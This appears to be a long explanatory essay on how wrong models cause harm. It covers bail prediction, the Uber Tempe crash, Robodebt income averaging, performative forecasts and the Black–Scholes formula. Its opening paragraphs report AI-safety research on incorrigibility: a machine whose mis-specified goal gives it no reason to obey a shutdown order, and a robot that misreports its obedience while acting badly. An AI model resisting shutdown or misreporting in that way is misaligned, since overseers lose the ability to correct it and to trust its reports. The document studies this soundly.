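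An off switch can fail as a safeguard when the machine's model of what people want is wrong. A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept being switched off, because the order is evidence of what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how a programming error can remove that reason. In its example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which makes the machine calculate the −50 as +54. The risky action then looks better whatever the person wants, so an order to stop gives the machine no reason to stop. In 5% of cases, the error is present and the risky action is really worth −50, which is enough to make the average result negative.

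Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, test whether its model can explain the orders, and keep obeying if the model can't. Carey replied that some errors would pass this check. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one might record that it had predicted every order correctly, then perform the bad action every time. He recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as one over whether a machine's freedom to override people is an advantage or a flaw. Making the machine less sure of its goal only partly solves the problem, because too much uncertainty makes it perform badly (*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025)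 proves that no single reward function meets five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind, and proposes separate safety goals that take priority over the task.

### The decision-maker the model replaces

People also act on wrong models, often worse ones, so these problems alone don't make a case for leaving decisions to people. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or other fixed procedure. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Part of the reason is probably that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas an expert's answer can vary. These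 studies compared only predictions and didn't measure what happened when somebody handed the decision to the formula.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, mainly according to the risk that they won't return to court. The researchers fitted a model to past cases and simulated using it in place of the judges. In the simulation, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

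The data show outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. A judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file, so jailed defendants may be riskier than released ones with the same record. If the model would release them, it could underestimate their risk, and the data wouldn't reveal the error. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

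Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by using the differences between judges. Cases are assigned roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the model pick ten more to jail. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. In such comparisons, the model did better. The method can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges jail. Judges may also care about things the model doesn't count, such as whether a defendant would lose a job, and a comparison based on court appearances would miss them.

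The evidence favours the model on the outcome it predicts, and it would be a mistake to reject it for errors that judges make more often. But when many people rely on one model, they share its errors. Sandberg (2015), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, warned that when a whole insurance industry relies on a few shared models, the companies make the same mistakes, so one bad surprise can ruin many of them at once. Judges with different habits make different mistakes, and Kleinberg and colleagues used their disagreements to test the model. If every judge followed the model's recommendation, there would be no lenient judges left to compare it with.

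## What happens to people who do not fit a model's assumptions?

When an organisation applies one model to everybody, its mistakes mostly affect people who do not fit the model's assumptions. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Between 2015 and 2019 an Australian welfare scheme called Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, often on the assumption that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. In both cases, acting on fixed assumptions was enough to cause harm, without any retraining.

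### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was driving itself at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when Herzberg, 49, started across the road from the central median. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the next few seconds from the car's records. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. Stopping in that distance would have taken about a quarter of the maximum braking Uber allowed the system.

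Whether the software braked depended on where it predicted she would go. It first labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and the label usually came with a goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along the lane. "Other" objects had no goal, and the software treated them as standing still. It then predicted a path by combining the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. It needed the history because a single position doesn't show which way an object is moving.

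The software's design failed to account for Herzberg in two ways. It stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed, and it gave no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's observed speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

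| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
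| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

For the first four seconds, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. Each time it changed her label, it had only one position to work from, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software had some history, but it also assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or bicycle, so it predicted that she would travel along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

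Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking beyond set limits of force and abruptness. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. The software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. It still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

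The lost second probably mattered. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from her. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes reached full force at once. Brakes take a moment to do that, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Uber used the delay because the system was still in development and the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Other drivers had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to sudden braking. The delay reduced the harm from false alarms but increased the harm when an alarm was real.

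### Would better training data have saved her?

Brian Christian used the crash as an example of a model enforcing its limits on the world. He attributed it to training data that lacked people walking bicycles, and the constant relabelling fits this explanation. A classifier trained on many such people would probably have settled on one label. If that label had been "pedestrian", the software could have used her movement to predict that she would cross.

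But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the investigators' technical account of the software, does not mention training data. Its explanation is that Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk and that the design did not account for jaywalkers. Uber had had chances to learn about them. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. The company also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

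More pictures of people with bicycles might have made the software's labels more consistent, but they would not have changed its rule about crosswalks or made it keep an object's history when the label changed. Both were design decisions, so the crash is more like the case of the robot whose list of features had no place for a sleeping baby than a simple shortage of data. Christian's broader point still holds, because the car did act on a model of the road in which nobody crossed outside a crosswalk.

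The city had made a similar assumption. The median had a brick path that appeared to lead to the road, and signs telling people to use the crosswalk 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for the 5.6 seconds before the impact, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

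This is a strong objection to blaming the crash on a bad model. Experimental software is bound to have gaps, and Uber had put a person in the car to deal with them. The NTSB partly agreed, saying that the danger of such gaps depends on the safeguards around them, but it criticised Uber's safeguards. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works typically have long lapses of attention, a problem called automation complacency, and Uber had done too little about it. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

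Uber had also removed safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

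The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division, which had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. It listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

Uber stopped road testing the next day and resumed it nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for a pedestrian crossing the road anywhere. It had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation using the crash's sensor data, the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started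 braking more than 4 seconds before it. The software contained other changes too, so the simulation does not show which fix mattered most.

### A year's pay in equal parts

Robodebt's model was much simpler than Uber's and involved no machine learning. Australians on income support report what they earn each fortnight, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. The law bases the benefit on actual earnings in each fortnight because the payments are meant to help people when they have little or no income. The tax office held a different figure, the total an employer had paid someone over a period, often the whole financial year.

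The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two sets of records. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, described the scheme this way in 2023. Much of the commission's overview appears in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

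Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights. The person claims benefits only while unemployed and truthfully reports no income. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | Actual earnings | Benefit due | Averaged earnings | Benefit due after averaging |
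|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each working fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$50 |
| Each jobless fortnight | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | A$50 |

The employer's total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income the benefit would be A$50, so each correct payment of A$500 looks A$450 too high. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850. The scheme usually added a 10% penalty, which would bring it to A$6,435.

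Suppose a second person actually earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, but claimed benefits for 13 of them and reported no income. This person owes A$5,850, yet their records are identical to the first person's: A$26,000 of income at the tax office and 13 fortnights of benefits with no reported earnings. No formula can distinguish the two people using only these records, so somebody has to find out when each person earned the money.

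More exact dates would have prevented the error in the first case. If the employer had reported that the job lasted 26 weeks, the system could have divided A$26,000 by 13 fortnights and found the correct A$2,000 a fortnight, with no debt. But employers did not have to report any period more exact than the financial year.

Robodebt's income averaging assumed steady pay. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that steady earnings are unlikely for many people outside standard full-time work, particularly students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. People often need benefits because their income has stopped or changed, so the assumption was especially likely to be false for the people the scheme applied it to.

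### How recipients had to disprove a debt

Averaging did less harm before Robodebt, when compliance officers first checked whether it applied. They used it in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it gave the right figure. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain large overpayments. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, require the employer to provide pay details.

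Under Robodebt, the department identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and planned to pursue them with as little staff time as possible, because most of the expected savings depended on it. It stopped asking employers for employment details and required recipients to supply them instead. Some of the jobs dated back five years, but the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful.

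Many recipients did not know that they had anything to disprove. The department wrote to addresses that were years old, and it deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. If nobody answered, the system spread the person's annual income evenly over the year. It could do the same when a person logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct, and it gave no warning that it would. The debt notice did not explain the calculation either.

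The department had early evidence that this would go wrong. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. According to the commission's findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, if the same happened at full scale, 60% of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

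Once the system had calculated a debt, the department could deduct it from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or bank account, or pass it to debt collectors. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that one Melbourne woman lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so a false debt that somebody paid counted as a success. A Centrelink worker who spoke out in January 2017 said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. Such a check would have shown the differences between the model's results and the data, which Box called residuals.

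### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 ministers received a document saying that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal going to Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

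Within months of the launch, in December 2016 and January 2017, Australian media carried many stories of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced them. Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that". The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Ministers instead defended it and maintained that nothing had changed.

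Outside checks failed too. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, Social Services gave a false account of why its 2014 advice no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the debts were accurate based on the information available, and officials cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, because tribunal members held that an average could not by itself prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Human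 Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

The government sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers. The Solicitor-General replied in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. Averaging gives the right answer under that same condition. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court declared in a second case, Amato, that an average was not enough to show that a debt existed.

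### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government announced that it would cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. These figures indicate how widely the department used averaging, but they do not measure how many of the debts were false, because some recipients had been overpaid and nobody went back to work out which ones.

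The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including one that the departments document the basis for the assumptions behind such schemes. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It recorded that some people had died by suicide after one of the departments raised debts against them, and that neither department had reviewed the whole scheme in response.

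In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two of them and no corrupt conduct by the other four. It found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. The NACC did not refer anyone for criminal charges.

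Recipients first received compensation in 2022, when the government paid about A$112 million. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that the payments resembled the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid, so they did not cover much of the distress. The law firm behind the class action later appealed, relying on what the Royal Commission had uncovered. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million as compensation for harm on 23 June 2026. The firm expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and from mid-2028 to begin paying people who chose an individual assessment.

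Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people the scheme affected registered for the new settlement. She puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In 2015 the government had expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Why one assumption lasted longer

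In Tempe, Uber's false assumption led to harm in under six seconds, and the company had dropped it within nine months. The Australian government kept its false assumption for nearly three years after the press had shown that it was wrong, and for about five years after government lawyers first questioned it. Uber had also held its assumption before the crash, but its operators had been encountering jaywalkers all along and had presumably been watching the road when it mattered.

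Both organisations had recently cut back the human checks that limited the harm from a false assumption. Uber went from two people in the car to one to run more cars, and Human Services replaced its officers' enquiries with an online form to pursue more debts. Each then relied on somebody else to catch the errors without properly warning that person. The operator heard no alarm when the car held back from braking, and the recipient did not know that confirming an annual total could create a debt.

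Robodebt's assumptions probably outlasted Uber's more because of what happened when they failed than because of the models themselves. A death on a public road brought in federal investigators and led Arizona's governor to suspend Uber's testing, and Uber gained nothing from software that ignored jaywalkers. Robodebt's errors affected households separately, and many of them brought in money. Officials could settle each complaint that reached a tribunal or a court and keep using the method. They stopped the averaging only when they faced a court case that they could not settle quietly and risked losing.

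Uber also had better evidence than many Robodebt recipients. The car had recorded its speed, labels and predictions several times a second, so Uber could run new software on the same data to see whether it would have braked. Many Robodebt recipients could have shown their true debt only with payslips they had thrown away years before.

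## How can a prediction make itself true or false?

Robodebt's averages were wrong about what people had earned, and no debt notice could change those earnings. But people can act on a prediction about the future before the outcome occurs, and their actions can change that outcome. Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction on the thing it predicts. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who called an utterance performative if saying it performs an action, as saying "I apologise" does.

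### A bank run and a traffic forecast

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely because people act on it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) illustrated this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Some queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent.

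Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $20 million in cash, and its loans are worth $90 million if borrowers repay them on schedule but only $60 million if the bank has to sell them at once. The bank is solvent because its cash and repaid loans would total $110 million. It survives if depositors withdraw no more than $20 million before the loans are repaid. If they all want their money today, the bank can raise only $80 million and it fails. A forecast of either survival or failure can therefore come true if enough depositors believe it.

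Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for beliefs that are false at first. He warned that they can last because whoever spread the rumour that a bank was insolvent will point to its failure as proof. His main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many of those workers, shut out of unions and most other jobs, then took work at firms whose staff were on strike. A unionist who checked his belief against events in his own industry would have found no error, because the exclusion had helped to produce those events. The evidence against the belief came from industries where unions had admitted Black workers and Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared.

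A self-negating prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the mathematics, gives the example of a traffic forecast. If a navigation app predicts that a bypass will take 20 minutes, drivers may crowd onto it until it takes 40. If the app had predicted 40 minutes, most of them would have stayed away and the bypass would have taken 20. The app is wrong in both cases, even if it has an excellent model of how traffic behaves when nobody sees a forecast.

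### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative forecast that reached a wide audience would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible. He thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

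A forecaster could try to allow for the public's reaction, but people will react to the adjusted forecast too. If the app corrects its first mistake by publishing 40 minutes, the bypass takes 20. If it then publishes 20, the bypass takes 40 again, and the forecasts could keep alternating for ever.

One forecast would come true, though. Suppose the bypass always takes 60 minutes minus the forecast. A forecast of 30 minutes then attracts just enough drivers to make the journey take 30. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying elections, showed that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

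The proof is short when there is only one number to predict. Let y be the published forecast and R(y) the outcome that follows, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuity means that R has no jumps, so a tiny change in the forecast can't cause a sudden change in the outcome. Now consider the gap between the two:

g(y) = R(y) − y

At y = 0 the gap g(y) is R(0), which is zero or more because no outcome is below 0. At y = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which is zero or less because no outcome is above 1. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function can't get from one side of zero to the other without passing through zero, so g(y) = 0 for some forecast y. At that point y = R(y), and the forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several numbers at once.

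Simon was interested in two ways that a forecast might influence voters. Suppose a private poll finds that a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. With an underdog effect, some voters turn against whoever is ahead. If each forecast point above 50% costs the candidate 0.4 points, then:

R(y) = 0.54 − 0.4(y − 0.5) = 0.74 − 0.4y

If the pollster publishes 54%, the candidate will get 52.4%. The forecast that comes true is 52.9%, the solution to y = 0.74 − 0.4y. If voters instead move towards the leader, in a bandwagon effect of the same size, R(y) becomes 0.34 + 0.4y and the forecast that comes true is 56.7%.

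The theorem guarantees at least one such forecast, but there may be more. Suppose the bandwagon effect is very strong, so that the candidate gets 40% after any forecast of 45% or less and 60% after any forecast of 55% or more. In between, the result rises steadily with the forecast. Forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% would each come true if published. A pollster could therefore make the candidate lose by publishing 40% or win by publishing 60%, and either forecast would be accurate.

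The theorem also doesn't tell the forecaster how to find R, and it doesn't apply if R jumps. Suppose the candidate's supporters stay at home when a forecast puts her at 50% or more, so she gets 48%, but turn out when the forecast is lower, so she gets 52%. No single-number forecast will then come true. Jumps like this arise whenever people act on a cut-off, for example when a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

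### Accurate forecasts can be useless

Perdomo (2025) solved both problems in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster who knows nothing about R can publish forecasts, watch what happens and adjust. If the outcomes stay within fixed limits, efficient methods lead to calibrated forecasts however people react. Events given a 30% chance then happen about 30% of the time, including within groups of people that the forecaster chooses to check. With 100 times as many observations, the guaranteed limit on the error falls to about a tenth of its previous size.

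If R jumps, the forecaster may have to choose at random between two forecasts. In the election with complacent supporters, a pollster could toss a coin and publish either exactly 50% or slightly less. The average forecast would match the average result, although each forecast would still miss by about two points.

This answers Morgenstern, but Perdomo also shows that it can be of little use. In his example, when the forecast is well away from 50%, the chance of the event is one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecast of 0% leads to a 1% chance, and a forecast of 100% leads to a 99% chance. The chance jumps at 50%, so the calibrated forecaster alternates between 50% and slightly more. The event then happens half the time, as predicted, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell when it will happen.

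Statisticians often score such forecasts by squared error, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25, about the worst possible score in this example. If the forecaster always published 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01. The 0% forecast is slightly miscalibrated but scores far better, because publishing it makes the event easier to predict.

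Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the world as it is. The same choice arises when engineers repeatedly refit a machine-learning model to data that its own predictions have influenced. Perdomo's example proves that a calibrated forecast can be very poor, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A forecast with low error can also lead to a bad result. For example, forecasting a 0% chance that a bank survives has the same tiny error as forecasting 100%, but the 0% forecast closes nearly every bank. Someone has to decide which outcome they want before choosing between the two forecasts.

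### A formula for option prices

Self-fulfilling predictions are easy to invent, but it is much harder to show that a real prediction made itself true. The best-known candidate is the Black–Scholes formula for the price of an option. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset such as a share at a set price on or before a set date. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their formula in 1973. Robert C. Merton, an economist and the son of the sociologist, derived the same equation in a different way. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options market, also opened in 1973.

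The reasoning behind the formula is easiest to follow with a share whose price can move only once. Suppose it costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow, and that borrowing for a day is free. An option to buy it tomorrow for $100 will be worth either $20 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by borrowing $60 and buying two thirds of a share. Tomorrow that holding will be worth $80 or $60, which leaves $20 or nothing after the trader repays the loan.

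Two thirds of a share costs $66.67, of which the trader borrows $60, so copying the option costs $6.67. If the option were selling for $8, the trader could sell it, buy the copy and keep $1.33 whatever happened to the share price. Trades that exploit price differences at little or no risk are called arbitrage. As traders sold more of these options, the price would fall towards $6.67.

Real share prices move all the time, so the trader has to keep adjusting the copy. For an option that the holder can use only on its final day, on a share that pays no dividends, the resulting price is:

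C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the current share price, K the price at which the holder may buy, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. σ is the share's volatility, which measures how much its price tends to vary over a year. If S and K are both $100, the option expires in a year and the interest rate is 5%, a volatility of 20% gives an option price of $10.45, and 30% gives $14.23. Traders can look up every input except the volatility, which they have to estimate.

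The formula assumes that traders can adjust their holdings continuously, pay no commission and never move the price by buying or selling. It also assumes that they can borrow and lend at the same riskless rate and freely sell shares short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. Finally, it assumes that the share price moves without sudden jumps and with constant volatility, so that changes in its logarithm follow a normal distribution. Many of these assumptions were plainly false in the early 1970s.

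### Did traders make the formula true?

MacKenzie and Millo (2003) studied the history of the Chicago exchange in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*. They argued that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage, not simply because it matched an existing pattern in prices.

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, drew on more than 60 interviews with finance theorists and people who worked in the markets. He reports that the formula fitted option prices only roughly at first, and that the fit improved rapidly during the 1970s. Market conditions were slowly becoming more like the formula's assumptions. Traders were also using the formula for what they called spreading, which meant buying options that looked cheap relative to others and selling those that looked expensive. This would have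 pushed prices towards the formula's values.

The economist Mark Rubinstein ran the most thorough early tests of the formula, using the exchange's own transaction records. The fit for 1976 to 1978 was good by the standards of social science, and it was better still for options on stock-market indices, which exchanges introduced in the early 1980s. But spreading traders were profiting from the same price gaps that Rubinstein measured, and closing them, so the formula's users had helped to produce the good fit.

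Even measuring how well the formula fit market prices took judgement. Rubinstein found one case where Polaroid's share price apparently stayed at $37.50 while the same option on it traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. He used weighted averages and left out trades from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when he thought other pressures distorted the prices. MacKenzie considers this sensible, but points out that it involved a view about which prices were natural. The formula also doesn't give a single price to test, because someone has to supply the volatility.

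On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 20%. If its annual volatility is 20%, a typical daily movement is a little over 1%, so such a fall is practically impossible under the formula's assumptions. After the crash the formula fit option prices markedly less well, and the fit has not recovered. Economists can see the change by putting an option's market price into the formula and solving for the volatility that would justify it. According to the formula, options on the same asset with the same final date should all give the same volatility, but after 1987 they no longer did. Options that would pay out in another crash became expensive compared with the formula's prices. Economists call this pattern the volatility skew.

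### Models that strengthen or undermine themselves

MacKenzie distinguishes two ways that using an economic model can affect how well it fits. Barnesian performativity, which he named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, makes the economy more like the model, while counterperformativity makes it less like the model. He also recognises weaker cases, where using a model changes nothing, or changes something that doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

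Index funds are a modest example of how a prediction can help make itself true. A standard theory of share prices implied that all investors would hold the same mix of risky assets, the whole market, which was obviously untrue. Financial economists also found that professional fund managers did not systematically beat the market. In the early 1970s, firms began to sell funds that simply held the shares in an index. As these funds became popular, the theory's prediction came closer to being true.

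The 1987 crash may be an example of counterperformativity. Many large investors had bought portfolio insurance, which used option theory to try to keep a portfolio's value from falling below a chosen floor, typically by selling as the market fell. That is a reasonable plan for one investor, whose sales hardly affect the price, but if many investors follow it, their sales can push the market down further and trigger more selling. Portfolio insurance may therefore have contributed to the crash that ended the formula's good fit, though MacKenzie thinks it is impossible to determine how much.

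Something similar happened in 1998 to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included Scholes and Robert C. Merton. Its success at arbitrage had led other firms to make similar trades. When Russia defaulted on its rouble bonds that August, firms that had lost money there sold other investments to cover their losses. Those sales moved prices against everyone with the same holdings and forced more sales. By September, fears that the fund would fail were making its failure more likely, much as in the elder Merton's story. A group of banks then put in new money.

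*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, treats Barnesian performativity as a new name for the elder Merton's idea. MacKenzie wanted a different term because "self-fulfilling prophecy" sounds like a false belief, and he did not think the formula was arbitrary. A prophecy also has to be believed, whereas a model built into software or a trading routine can affect prices even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it.

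### Or was the formula simply right?

A sceptic could say that Black and Scholes found roughly the right price and that traders took a few years to learn it. The arbitrage argument supports this. If the formula had given twice the right price, anyone who used it to buy options would have lost money to the sellers. MacKenzie agrees that most formulas could not have made themselves true for long. Healy (2006) raises a related difficulty. Markets consist of what people do, so any theory that people use in a market is, in a weak sense, part of it. That is true, but the claim about Chicago has to be stronger to be interesting.

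MacKenzie's main reply is that prices stopped fitting the formula after 1987. If the formula were simply the right way to price options, and traders had gradually learned this, prices should have stayed close to it. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) had already described the formula's performativity as incomplete and specific to a period.

The breakdown shows that the formula was not permanently right, but it doesn't show why the formula fit prices well before 1987. Traders may have ignored the risk of a crash because the formula left it out, in which case the formula was shaping prices. They may also have ignored it because there had been no such crash for decades. To tell these explanations apart, we would want a similar exchange where nobody used the formula, and there wasn't one. MacKenzie accepts that we can't be certain. Most plausibly, the formula began as a fair approximation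 and trading on it made it a closer one for about a decade, though how much closer is unclear.

### The same problem in economic policy

Governments run into performativity when they use a model to choose a policy. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do. This is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose that in past data unemployment was lower when inflation was high, because firms mistook a general rise in prices for extra demand and hired more staff. A government might then raise inflation to create jobs. Once firms and workers expect the inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the extra hiring stops. The old model could have fitted every past year well and still led to bad policy. Economists responded by building models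 in which people's expectations match the model's own predictions. In effect, they look for a forecast that stays true when everyone acts on it. Such a model can still mislead a government if the public expects something else.

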